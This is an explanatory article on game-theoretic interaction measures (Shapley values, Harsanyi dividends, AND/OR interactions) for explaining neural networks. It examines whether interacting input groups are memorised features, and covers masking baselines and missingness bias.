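# Groups of interacting inputs as learned features in neural networks: how to find them and test whether they are memorised

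## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and shifts each weight a little to reduce the error. A trained network can recognise a person in a photograph or tell a favourable film review from a hostile one, but nobody wrote the rules it follows, and reading the weights one by one does not reveal them. Researchers in explainable AI try to recover a usable description of those rules from the trained network.

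Many methods for explaining neural networks give each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Such a number is hard to interpret when parts count only in combination. In a review that reads "not bad", the word "bad" alone suggests an unfavourable review and "not" alone suggests neither; the favourable meaning comes from the pair. An interaction is the part of the output that a group of inputs produces jointly, beyond what its members and smaller subgroups produce. Researchers can calculate interactions for any trained network, though this takes some computation. It is harder to establish whether the network has learned these groups, a question that researchers in Shanghai answered confidently in 2021.

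### The 2021 claim

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*, proposed that inputs which interact strongly form a coalition, a group that affects the output as one unit. They describe the coalition as "a prototype feature" that "is memorized by the DNN" (deep neural network, one with many layers) and then used for inference, that is, to compute an output for a given input.

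They gave the example of a network that detects people, for which the face is a prototype feature made up of the eyes, nose and mouth. These parts contribute to the detection only in combination.

The face is a natural example and easy to believe, but the paper offered it as an illustration and did not test it. Its quantitative experiments used text, after a check on artificial formulas with known groupings. Its only result on images was a picture showing which surroundings strengthen the interaction between two chosen squares of a photograph. Later in 2021, *A Hypothesis for the Aesthetic Appreciation in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021), from the same university group, used the face again, now labelled a "toy example", and added a dog whose eyes, nose, mouth and ears make up a head. It also warned that "concept" meant features for certain shapes or textures, and that the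 group might not match anything a person has a name for.

The group is now more careful. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, describe interactions as "primitive inference patterns" and concede that these are only one possible representation of what a network computes. They did measure interactions among nine annotated parts of real faces, but in a network that detects eyeglasses, a different task from the one in the 2021 example.

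The 2021 sentence conflates a claim about the network's behaviour with a claim about its training history. By changing the input and observing the score, an investigator can establish that some inputs affect the output jointly. But this does not show that the network memorised the group during training. Any function that is not a sum of separate terms, one for each input, has interactions, and this includes a network with random weights that has never processed a training example.

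### Scores, masking and games

Any measurement of this kind first needs a single number to explain. An image classifier produces one raw score per class, and a final step (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. Zhang and colleagues used the raw score of the correct class, such as the score for "person" in a network that detects people.

The next step is to divide the input into input variables, which are units that the investigator can keep or remove, such as patches of an image, parts of a face or words of a sentence. A network usually needs an input of full size, so the investigator removes a variable by masking it, which means replacing it with an uninformative baseline value. In the 2021 experiments on text the baseline was zero, so a masked word became a string of zeros in the network's numerical encoding of the sentence. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ variables and $S$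 for any subset of them. $v(S)$ is the score when the variables in $S$ are kept and the rest are masked. Four face parts give $2^4 = 16$ masked versions of the picture, including the untouched one and the one with every part masked. Dividing an image into a grid of 16 by 16 squares gives $2^{256}$ versions, more than $10^{77}$, which is too many for any computer to run through.

The function $v$ has the same form as a cooperative game. In game theory such a game consists of a set of players and a rule that states how much each possible team can earn. Here the input variables are the players, and the score is what a team earns. The borrowing is useful because game theorists had already worked out how to divide a team's earnings. Lloyd Shapley proposed his solution in the early 1950s, and in a later exposition, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*,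 described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. In symbols, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The formula gives the average change in the score when $i$ joins, taken over every possible order in which the players can join one at a time. The fraction in front of the bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$.

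In one of Shapley's own examples, a left glove and a right glove together are worth a dollar, and an odd glove is worth nothing. Suppose Ann and Ben each hold a right glove and Carol holds a left one. Ann adds a dollar only if she comes after Carol and before Ben, which happens in one of the six possible orders of arrival, so her value is 1/6. Ben's is the same. Carol adds a dollar whenever she is not the first to arrive, so her value is 4/6. The three values add up to the dollar that the whole group earns, and this adding-up is one of four properties of the rule. The other three are that interchangeable players receive equal amounts, that a player who adds the same amount to every team receives exactly that amount, and that values add when two games are added together. Shapley proved in his 1953 paper that no other rule has all four.

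### Interaction and order

A Shapley value tells an investigator how much credit a player gets but not how the player earned it. If Ann and Carol play without Ben, each has a value of 50 cents. Two people who each find 50 cents in the street and have nothing to do with one another also have values of 50 cents. The interaction separates these cases. Zhang and colleagues define it as the additional reward that a group brings by acting as one player:

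$$B(A) = \phi(A) - \sum_{i \in A} \phi(i).$$

In the first term, the members of group $A$ join the game as a single player. In each term of the sum, one member plays while the rest of $A$ stays out.

With all three glove owners in the game, Ann and Carol as a pair always earn a dollar, whether or not Ben has arrived, so $\phi(A)$ is 1. Without Carol, Ann earns nothing because she and Ben both have right gloves. Without Ann, Carol can still pair up with Ben, and her value is 1/2. The interaction of Ann and Carol is therefore $1 - 0 - 1/2 = +1/2$. The interaction of Ann and Ben is $1/2 - 1/2 - 1/2 = -1/2$, which is negative because their gloves are substitutes. The eyes in a photograph could also interact negatively if one visible eye were enough for the network.

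A group of three or more inputs contains smaller groups, whose interactions can contribute to its total effect. Suppose a face detector's score rises by 0.2 when the eyes, the nose or the mouth is shown alone, by 1.0 when the eyes and nose are shown together, and by 3.0 when all three are shown. The other two pairs add nothing beyond the separate effects of their parts. The surplus of all three over their separate effects is $3.0 - 0.6 = 2.4$. Of this, 0.6 comes from the eyes and nose as a pair, and only the remaining 1.8 depends on having all three. The 2021 measure $B$ gives the total of 2.4. Positive and negative contributions can cancel in such a total, a problem that the 2021 algorithm for dividing inputs into coalitions was built to handle. Cheng and colleagues instead isolated the part that depends on the whole group, which is 1.8 here. Later work from the same research group, which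 splits the output into AND and OR interactions, also assigns a separate effect to each set of variables.

The order of an interaction is the number of input variables in it. In the invented detector, the surplus of 0.6 has order two and the 1.8 has order three. (Earlier papers by the same research group, on interactions between two variables, used "order" for the complexity of the surroundings in which the pair acts.) Among $n$ variables there are $2^n - n - 1$ groups of two or more, or 11 for four variables and 1,013 for ten. The face example, taken literally, is a claim about an interaction of order three, or of order four if the eyes count separately. A network whose score rose only through pairs, such as eyes with nose and nose with mouth, would have many interactions but no face feature in the sense of that claim.

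### What "prototype" means here

Most readers will understand a prototype as a typical example. Psychologists use the word for the most central members of a category, and machine-learning researchers have adapted the idea in part-prototype models, which explain a classification in the form "this looks like that". Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers on these models in *This looks like what?*. The first such model, ProtoPNet, turns an image into a grid of numerical vectors and compares each one with a fixed stock of learned prototype vectors. It keeps the best match for each prototype and scores each class by a weighted sum of these matches. Training replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image, so the prototype can be shown as a picture, such as a beak or a patch of wing from a particular photograph.

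A prototype feature in the 2021 sense is a set of positions in one input, together with a number for their joint effect. It contains no template, and calculating it involves no comparison with a typical case. The method also works on networks that were not designed to hold prototypes. If the patches over the eyes, nose and mouth interact strongly, this shows that the score depends on those patches jointly, but not that the network matches the picture against a stored typical face. To learn which patch contents produce the interaction, an investigator has to vary them or look at many images.

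### What "memorise" means here

The second ambiguous word matters more. To memorise can mean to store a pattern that recurs in the data, as a child learns what faces look like from seeing many of them. It can also mean to fit individual training examples, as a student learns the answers to last year's exam. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word in the exam sense. Vitaly Feldman formalised it in 2019: a network has memorised an example if it predicts the label correctly only when that example was among its training data. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) contains the corresponding score for an example $x$ with label $y$,

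$$\text{mem}(x,y) = P(\text{correct on } x \mid \text{trained with } x) - P(\text{correct on } x \mid \text{trained without } x),$$

with the probabilities taken over the randomness of training. An example that the network gets right 95 per cent of the time after training on it, and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, scores 0.85.

The face example depends on the recurring-pattern sense, and the exam sense would undermine it. Given a training photograph of a person beside a red car, a network could learn to answer "person" for that one picture from a patch of sleeve together with a patch of car door. The two patches would interact strongly and be measured as a coalition, and the network would have memorised it. But the coalition would not be a feature of people, and it would be useless on the next photograph. The interaction values for that single picture look the same whether the coalition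 is a recurring pattern or specific to that picture.

This is a practical worry, because ordinary training leaves a good deal of example-specific information in a network. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image an extra random label, fixed at the start, and added an output layer to predict it. The rest of the network trained only on the correct labels. Since a random label is unrelated to the image's content, the added layer can succeed only if the network's internal features identify individual images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, it got about 70 per cent of the random labels right.

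Good accuracy on new images does not show which kind of memorising took place either. When Becker and colleagues penalised the network for features that revealed the random labels, accuracy on unseen ImageNet pictures rose to a peak of 68.5 per cent, 1.5 percentage points above the baseline. On CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset, the same penalty reduced accuracy on unseen pictures. They hypothesise that where a dataset has too few examples of some kind of thing, a new picture may still resemble one memorised picture. A coalition found in an accurate network is therefore not necessarily a shared pattern.

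Comparing separately trained networks is more informative. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained sets of 20 image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. With the true labels, the networks gave similar predictions on both training images and unseen ones. With randomly assigned labels, which a network can fit only example by example, they came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they grew more confident and disagreed more. Fitting individual examples thus led the networks to different solutions. Attri and Guth compared predictions in small networks and did not compute interactions, so extending this result to coalitions is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a coalition that also appears in other images and other networks is much more likely to be a recurring pattern than one that appears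 once.

### The questions to settle

Testing the 2021 claim on a particular network requires answering seven questions in order, because each answer depends on the ones before it.

1. What should the investigator mask, and with what? The choice of score, of input variables and of baseline value fixes $v(S)$, and every later number comes from $v(S)$. A black square is not neutral in a photograph of the night sky.
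2. Which variables interact, and how strongly?
3. Which variables belong in one group? Interactions overlap, since the eyes may interact with the nose and also with the hair, so a list of strong interactions does not yet divide the input into coalitions.
4. Do a few groups account for the output? If explaining one picture takes hundreds of groups, each with a small effect, then calling any one of them a feature means little.
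5. Do the same groups recur in other images of the class, and in other networks trained on the same task?
6. Do they generalise? A network can apply a pattern to many training images and still be wrong to do so, because the pattern is an accident of that dataset. The usual check compares the network with a reference model, a second network trained on held-out data.
7. Does the arrangement of the parts matter? Masking leaves every remaining part in its place, so a strong interaction among eyes, nose and mouth is compatible with a network that would give the same score to a face with the mouth above the eyes.

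## Choosing the output, the input variables and the baseline value

An investigator has to choose the output, the input variables and the baseline value before computing any interaction. Different choices can yield different groups of interacting inputs from the same network and image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, surveyed methods that divide a network's output among its inputs and concluded that all of them rely on such assumptions. They ask researchers to publish these assumptions with their results.

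### The output

Besides the raw score of the correct class, an investigator can use its log odds, which the Shanghai group has used in much of its work since 2021:

$$v(S) = \log \frac{p(S)}{1 - p(S)},$$

where $p(S)$ is the probability that the network assigns to that class when only the variables in $S$ are visible. A probability of 0.5 gives log odds of 0, and a probability of 0.95 gives about 2.9.

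The probability is a poor choice of output because it cannot rise above 1. Suppose that the log odds start at 0 and that two patches each independently add 3 to them. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.95 with either patch alone and to 0.998 with both. The pair therefore shows an interaction of −0.41, which comes entirely from the upper limit on the probability.

The choice between raw score and log odds is closer. If $z_c$ is the raw score of the correct class and $z_j$ the raw score of another class $j$, the log odds equal

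$$z_c - \log \sum_{j \neq c} e^{z_j}.$$

The softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not change a network's predictions. If that amount varied with the input, the interactions in the raw score would change even though the predictions did not. The interactions in the log odds would stay the same, because the shared amount cancels.

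The drawback of log odds is that they mix in evidence about other classes. Suppose one patch adds 4 to the raw score for "dog", another adds 4 to the score for "cat", and neither affects "person". All the scores start at 0, and no class score contains an interaction. The log odds of "person" are −0.69 with both patches masked, −4.02 with either one visible and −4.69 with both visible. The second patch lowers the log odds much less than the first, so the two have an interaction of about +2.65 for "person", even though neither contains any evidence of a person. This cannot happen with only two classes, because the log odds are then the difference between two raw scores. An investigator can check for this effect by computing both outputs, since a coalition that appears in the log odds but not in the raw score probably reflects competition between the other classes.

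For a language model, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) use as the output the log odds of the next token (the word or piece of a word that the model produces after the prompt). This number is well defined but covers only one step. If the model answers with a whole sentence, the investigator has to repeat the analysis for each token, and the interactions behind an opening "The" may have little to do with the content of the answer.

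### The input variables

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, far too many for an exact calculation, so researchers work with about ten larger units.

Image patches are the simplest input variables. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses ten patches chosen at random from each image. Choosing at random keeps the investigator's expectations out of the selection, but patches cut across objects, and some may contain only sky.

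With annotated parts, a variable means the same thing in every picture, so "nose" in one face corresponds to "nose" in the next. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, grouped the roughly 2,500 points of each 3D shape into eight to ten labelled parts, such as a motorbike's seat and front wheel, to keep the number of variables manageable. However, someone has to draw the parts by hand, and the method can only find groupings of those parts. The nine face parts in the 2026 eyeglasses experiment include the eyes, nose and cheeks but not the glasses, so an interaction between the left eye, the nose and the right eye in that network may simply represent a pair of glasses lying across all three.

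For ordinary photographs, Zhang and colleagues masked blocks of an early feature map rather than pixels or parts. This map is the grid of numbers that the first few layers compute from the picture. Each location in the grid holds one number per channel, and each channel records the response of one learned filter. Their procedure had five steps.

1. Run the image through the early layers. For VGG-16, an older image classifier, they stopped after the fourth activation layer, where the map is 112 by 112. For three sizes of ResNet, a later design, they stopped at the end of the second stage, where it is 56 by 56.
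2. Trim the edges so that the map divides by five, taking one row or column from each side for VGG and three for ResNet. Then cut it into a 5 by 5 grid, which gives 25 blocks.
3. Keep the ten blocks with the largest average activation as the input variables.
4. Mask a block by overwriting every location in it with the same baseline vector, which has one fixed value per channel. The other fifteen blocks always stay as they are.
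5. Run the remaining layers on each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ masked maps and record the log odds of the correct class.

They did this for 1,000 photographs, one from each category of ImageNet's validation set. For language models, they hand-picked ten words or phrases from each prompt and replaced the embeddings of those words or phrases (the model's numerical encodings of tokens) with a baseline embedding.

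This set-up makes exact computation possible but misses some patterns. With the usual 224-pixel input, a block covers about 40 by 40 pixels. If a small face fits inside one block, the eyes, nose and mouth count as one variable, and their joint effect looks like the effect of a single input. The same happens to words inside a hand-picked phrase.

Patterns that involve the fifteen permanently visible blocks are also lost, or appear under the wrong label. For AND interactions the distortion has an exact form. Let $O$ be the set of blocks that are never masked, and let $I$ be the interactions that an investigator would find by treating all 25 blocks as variables. The measured interaction of a group $T$ of kept blocks is then

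$$I_{\text{measured}}(T) = \sum_{U \subseteq O} I(T \cup U),$$

a sum of $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ terms. If the eyes and the nose are among the ten kept blocks and the mouth is not, a true three-way interaction appears as an interaction between eyes and nose, with order two instead of three. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel in the sum. Interactions that lie entirely among the fifteen blocks become part of the starting score, which describes a picture that is still three-fifths visible.

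Selecting the most active blocks favours the busiest regions of the image, because filters in early layers respond mostly to edges, colours and textures. These regions are not necessarily the ones that matter for the class. For example, the ten selected blocks could leave out a plain face in front of patterned wallpaper.

Masking a block at this depth also does not remove all the information about that part of the photograph. In ResNet-50, each location at the chosen layer depends on a window of the photograph 35 pixels wide, nearly the width of a block, so overwriting the block over the nose leaves some information about the nose in the neighbouring blocks.

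Covering all 25 blocks would require more than 33 million masked maps per image. For a separate check that needed the whole grid, Zhang and colleagues merged neighbouring blocks into twelve pairs and left one block single, giving 13 variables and 8,192 masked maps. Merging covers the whole image, but it also hides interactions between the two blocks in each pair. An investigator who doubts a coalition can use both approaches on the same image, or replace some of the ten blocks with others, and check whether the coalition still appears.

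No theory determines the right way to divide an input into variables. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, illustrate this with the phrase "raining cats and dogs". One analyst may use words as the variables and keep "raining" whole, while another may use tokens and split it into "rain" and "-ing". Suppose the model's score shifts towards "heavy rain" only when the whole phrase is present. The word-level analyst then finds an interaction of order four, and the token-level analyst finds one of order five. If "rain" and "-ing" have a joint effect of their own, the token-level analyst measures it as an interaction, and the word-level analyst counts it as part of the effect of "raining".

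Neither analyst has made a mistake. The four properties that single out the Shapley value take the list of players as given, so they cannot determine what the players should be. Accuracy cannot determine this either, because under any division the full set of interactions exactly reproduces the network's score on every masked input that the division allows. The credit for "raining" as a unit can also differ from the summed credit of "rain" and "-ing", and Zheng and colleagues use such conflicts to judge whether a group makes a good unit. The order of an interaction therefore depends on both the network and the chosen division.

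### The baseline value

A player can be absent from a cooperative game, but most networks have no way to represent an absent input variable. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) points out that a baseline has to be a possible input, so a variable masked with the baseline value looks the same as one that really has that value. A black patch in a brain scan may be a masked region or ordinary dark background. In a table where 0, 1, 2 and 3 stand for four categories, masking a variable with zero assigns it to the first category.

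Researchers choose the baseline largely by type of data. Li and Zhang used zero for handwritten digits and the dataset average for tabular data and photographs of faces and birds. For 3D point clouds, they moved the points of each masked part to the centre of the cloud, so the points no longer outlined a shape. For language models, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues replaced each masked word with a mask token.

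A bad baseline can create interactions that are not in the function at all. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, show this with the function

$$f = w\,(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$$

at the input $x_p = 3$, $x_q = 4$, where it equals $w$. With baselines of 2 and 3, masking either variable makes the product zero. The whole output is then one AND interaction of size $w$ between the two variables, and each has a Shapley value of $w/2$. With baselines of 1 and 1, the same calculation gives a starting score of $2w$, an effect of $-4w$ for $x_p$ alone, $-3w$ for $x_q$ alone and an interaction of $6w$. These still add up to $w$, but the Shapley values are now $-w$ and 0. Ren and colleagues prove that, for products of this kind, $m$ wrong baselines can split one interaction into as many as $2^m$ effects, most of them of lower order.

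The formula here shows the correct baseline, but a real network has no such formula, so the researchers needed another test. They reasoned that good masking should remove the interactions in a picture without creating new ones. They masked random regions of 20 handwritten digits (from the MNIST dataset) and 20 small colour photographs (from CIFAR-10), measured the total strength of the interactions that remained or appeared, and subtracted the strength that pure noise produces. They divided the result by the total strength in the original picture to get a score, where lower is better.

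| Baseline | Digits | Photographs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 | Adds black regions |
| Dataset mean | 0.30 | 0.80 | Adds grey regions whose borders may form edges |
| Blurred original | 0.42 | 0.73 | Leaves coarse shapes in place |
| Plausible values given the visible part | 0.38 | 0.40 | Needs a good model of the data |
| Learned value | 0.22 | 0.12 | Expensive to compute |

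Among the simple baselines, zero was the worst for digits and the best for photographs. On digits it left more interaction than the original image had, which makes it a questionable choice for Li and Zhang's digit experiments.

The comparison favours the learned baseline, because the researchers adjusted it to shrink low-order interactions and baselines score better on the test when they leave little interaction. Stronger support for the learned baseline comes from 100 artificial functions with known correct baselines, where the learned values were right about 98 per cent of the time. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, also learned baselines, starting from the dataset mean and allowing only small movements away from it. They acknowledge that sparsity depends on the baseline as well as on the network, and call the best definition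 of a baseline an open problem. When an investigator tunes the baseline until few interactions remain, the small number is partly a result of the tuning.

Other groups have measured how much the baseline matters, mostly for credit given to single inputs. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) found that it can have a "dramatic impact" with tabular data. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gives the same warning about choosing between zero, mean and median. Averages can hide the effect. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) tested networks that predict physical fields such as heat or fluid flow. The baseline had almost no effect on average faithfulness, but two baselines gave very different explanations for one sample of flow through porous material.

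Interaction scores may be more sensitive to the baseline than scores for single inputs. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) presents a fast way to approximate both and compares the results with exact values on small molecular graphs, using three baselines. For Shapley values, which score single inputs, the similarity to the exact values was at least 0.976 out of 1 under every baseline. For interactions between pairs, it was about 0.87 with a baseline of zero or the mean, but only 0.72 with a baseline of ones, which made the scores of masked graphs vary about thirty times as much. The experiment tested the accuracy of the approximation, not whether the same pairs stand out under different baselines.

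### Are masked inputs too strange to trust?

Most networks have never processed a photograph with a third of its squares blacked out, so their output on one may reflect how unusual the input is rather than which parts are missing. This problem is serious for interactions, because computing even a three-way interaction requires a score for all eight ways of masking or keeping its three parts.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed that the baseline value can bias a model's predictions. They blacked out patches of ImageNet pictures and gave them to a ResNet-50, whose predictions drifted towards a few classes that resemble the mask, such as maze and crossword puzzle. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most changed predictions had little to do with the original content. They also ran LIME, a method that scores image regions by masking them,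 with eight different baseline colours. The top-ranked regions for different colours overlapped hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

One option is to remove regions without replacing them. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes them as a set of tokens, so an investigator can delete the tokens of a masked patch. Jain and colleagues found that the network then mostly kept its prediction or moved to a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) relies on the same property. Deleting tokens does not work for convolutional networks such as VGG and ResNet, because they need a complete grid, and much of the evidence on interactions in images comes from these networks. The feature-block method avoids black squares in the picture, but the later layers still receive a flat region that few real photographs would produce.

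Retraining helps convolutional networks. When Jain and colleagues removed half the patches at random during training, ResNet's predictions became much more stable under masking. But the retrained network's coalitions may differ from those of the original, so they may not show what the original memorised.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, argue that missingness bias is more superficial than it looks. In their example, a network that correctly reported a tumour in a brain scan switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions, although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by how much the frequency of each predicted class changes when they remove features at random. To correct it without changing the network, they fit a linear correction to its class scores so that its prediction on a masked input matches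 its prediction on the complete one. This reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, often by more than retraining did, though retraining did better on the brain scans.

Their result does not carry over directly to coalitions, because they tested rankings of single features, not interactions. An interaction is calculated by adding and subtracting scores, so a single linear correction replaces each class's interactions with a weighted sum of all classes' interactions. This may remove interactions that masking did not cause. The correction is also meant to recover the original answer even when the mask covers the evidence for it, which could hide some of the effects that an investigator wants to measure.

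Ren, Zhou and colleagues reject the premise that an input that looks odd to a person must produce abnormal features in the network. They found that white noise triggered far fewer strong interactions than normal images did. This is a reasonable reply to a general dismissal of masking, but it does not show that any particular baseline is sound. Their own comparison shows that the common baselines fail to remove some interactions or add new ones.

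To check for these symptoms, an investigator can mask every variable and see whether the model still makes a confident prediction, which would mean that the baseline itself carries information. If predictions on randomly masked inputs fall mostly into a few classes, as they did for ResNet-50, the scores partly reflect the mask. The most direct test is to repeat the calculation with a second, quite different baseline, such as a blur instead of the mean, and to set aside any coalition that appears with only one of them.

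## Computing the interactions between inputs

Once an investigator has chosen the output, the input variables and the baseline value, the network gives a score for every masked version of the input, and the interactions can be calculated from these scores. With about ten variables, the calculation is exact and takes about a minute per input, not counting the time to run the network. With hundreds of variables, there are too many masked versions to run the network on all of them, so the investigator needs a search method that relies on most interactions being negligible.

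### AND interactions

An AND interaction appears only when every variable in a group is visible. For a group $S$ its size is

$$I(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L),$$

where $L$ runs over all subsets of $S$, from the empty set to $S$ itself. For a single variable $i$ this is $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, the change in the score when $i$ alone becomes visible. For a pair it is $v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset)$. The last term is there because the two subtractions remove the starting score twice. Game theorists call $I(S)$ the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi.

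Suppose a face detector works with three parts, the eyes (E), the nose (N) and the mouth (M), and produces the invented scores below. (The upright N is the nose; $N$ in formulas is still the set of all variables.)

| Visible parts | Score | AND interaction of exactly these parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 |
| N | 0 | 0 |
| M | 1 | 1 |
| E, N | 1 | 0 |
| E, M | 3 | 1 |
| N, M | 1 | 0 |
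| E, N, M | 8 | 5 |

The eyes and the mouth add 1 each by themselves. Together they score 3, so the pair has an interaction of $3 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 1$. For all three parts,

$$I(\text{ENM}) = 8 - (1 + 3 + 1) + (1 + 0 + 1) - 0 = 5.$$

The three-way interaction can also be computed from the interaction of eyes and mouth, which is 1 when the nose is masked and $8 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 6$ when it is always visible. The difference is again 5. An investigator who never masked the nose would report an interaction of 6 between eyes and mouth. Permanently visible blocks cause this same distortion in the feature-block experiments.

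The interactions add up to the output. For any set $T$ of visible variables,

$$v(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} I(S).$$

With all three parts visible, the sum is $1 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 8$. With only the eyes and mouth visible, it is $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$. The sum always equals $v(T)$, which we can show by substituting the definition of $I(S)$ and collecting the terms that contain a particular score $v(L)$. Each set $S$ that contains $L$ and lies within $T$ contributes $v(L)$ once, with a plus or a minus sign. If $T$ has any variables beyond those in $L$, exactly half of these sets give a plus and half a minus, so they cancel, leaving only $v(T)$.

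No other measure of AND effects has this property, because the equations determine the interactions one at a time, starting with the empty set, then the single variables, then the pairs, and so on. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, call the property faithfulness, and it is the Shanghai group's main mathematical argument for using this measure. (Two formulas in their note have $v(S)$ where $v(L)$ belongs, which would make almost every interaction zero.) But the property holds for any function of masked inputs, even an untrained network, so an exact match is not evidence that the network has learned anything. The match is informative only if a few interactions are enough to produce it.

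Splitting each interaction evenly among its members gives the Shapley values. The eyes and the mouth each receive their own 1, half of the pair's 1 and a third of the 5, or about 3.17. The nose receives only a third of the 5, or about 1.67. The values add up to 8, but they do not show that the nose contributes nothing until both other parts are visible.

### OR interactions

Some inputs carry redundant evidence. In Li and Zhang's example, a review calls a film "boring and disappointing", and either word alone would make the review unfavourable. An OR interaction is an effect that appears when at least one variable in the group is visible.

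AND interactions can describe an OR relationship, but they need many terms to do so. Suppose a detector's score rises from 0 to 1 when either eye is visible and stays at 1 when both are. The AND interactions are 1 for the left eye, 1 for the right eye and −1 for the pair. The same rule would need seven AND interactions for three interchangeable parts and 1,023 for ten, with positive signs for odd numbers of parts and negative signs for even numbers.

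The formula for OR interactions comes from swapping the masked and visible states. "At least one eye is visible" is false only when both eyes are masked, and "both eyes are masked" is an AND condition. So the investigator relabels the scores by which variables are masked instead of which are visible, applies the AND formula, and changes the sign because the effect now disappears when the condition holds:

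$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(N \setminus L) \quad \text{for } S \neq \emptyset.$$

For the two eyes, the relabelled scores are 1 with nothing masked, 1 with either eye masked and 0 with both masked. The AND formula gives $0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$ for the pair and 0 for each eye. Reversing the sign gives a single OR interaction of $+1$, between the two eyes. The score for a set $T$ of visible variables is $v(\emptyset)$ plus the sum of all OR interactions that include at least one variable in $T$.

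OR interactions alone can reproduce any set of scores, as AND interactions alone can. The invented face detector needs seven OR effects: 7 for the eyes, 5 for the nose, 7 for the mouth, −5, −6 and −5 for the three pairs, and 5 for the whole group. These match all eight scores exactly, as do the four non-zero AND interactions, so researchers need a further rule to choose between the two descriptions.

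### Dividing the score between the two kinds

The rule that Li and Zhang use is to choose the description with the smallest total effect. They write the score as a sum of two parts, $v = v_{\text{and}} + v_{\text{or}}$, compute AND interactions from one part and OR interactions from the other, and look for the division that minimises

$$\sum_{S} |I_{\text{and}}(S)| + \sum_{S} |I_{\text{or}}(S)|.$$

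Counting the non-zero effects would measure brevity more directly, but the count is very hard to minimise. The sum of absolute values is a standard substitute that a computer can minimise efficiently and tends to make many effects exactly zero. For the face detector, this sum is 8 with only AND interactions and 40 with only OR interactions.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, give the whole procedure as an algorithm:

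1. Run the network on all $2^n$ masked inputs and record the scores.
2. For each masked input $L$, set $v_{\text{and}}(L) = \tfrac{1}{2}v(L) + \gamma_L$ and $v_{\text{or}}(L) = \tfrac{1}{2}v(L) - \gamma_L$, where $\gamma_L$ is an adjustable number.
3. Compute the AND interactions from $v_{\text{and}}$ and the OR interactions from $v_{\text{or}}$.
4. Adjust the numbers $\gamma_L$ to reduce the sum of absolute effects, and repeat until it stops falling.
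5. Keep the interactions whose absolute effect exceeds a chosen threshold.

In language models, this gives, for example, an AND interaction of 0.87 between "strong" and "spatial", which raises the score of the next word "variation". It also gives an OR interaction of −0.53 between "fly" and "airspace", so either word lowers the score of the next word "rules" by 0.53.

The rule does not always give a unique answer. Another description of the face detector also reproduces every score with a total of 8: an OR interaction of 1 between eyes and mouth, an AND interaction of 2 between them, and the three-way AND interaction of 5. This description treats the eyes and mouth as substitutes with an extra effect when both appear, whereas the first has each contributing separately. The ambiguity is general, because the sum of any two binary variables equals their OR plus their AND. The three-way interaction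 is 5 in every description with a total of 8, which is reassuring for the face claim, but low-order effects can depend on where the optimisation stops. An investigator can rerun the optimisation from several starting values of $\gamma_L$ and report only the interactions that stay the same.

Published counts of interactions are not always comparable. For example, *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) includes both AND and OR interactions when reporting effects by order, but only AND interactions when counting salient ones.

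### Cost

Running the network takes most of the computation. The number of runs doubles with each added variable, from 1,024 for ten variables to 8,192 for 13 and more than a million for 20. For ten variables, Lou and colleagues run the masked prompts through a language model in two batches of 512, then spend 30 to 60 seconds adjusting the split. Computing the interactions from the scores takes much less computation. Applying the AND formula directly to ten variables means adding $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ terms, which a computer does almost instantly.

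The calculation also works on a network's intermediate layers. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, trained a linear classifier on the features of each layer and used its log odds as the score. In most of their networks, early and middle layers already contained the interactions of the final output, along with many redundant ones that later layers removed. Interactions computed this way show what a linear classifier can extract from a layer, but the network itself may use the same features differently.

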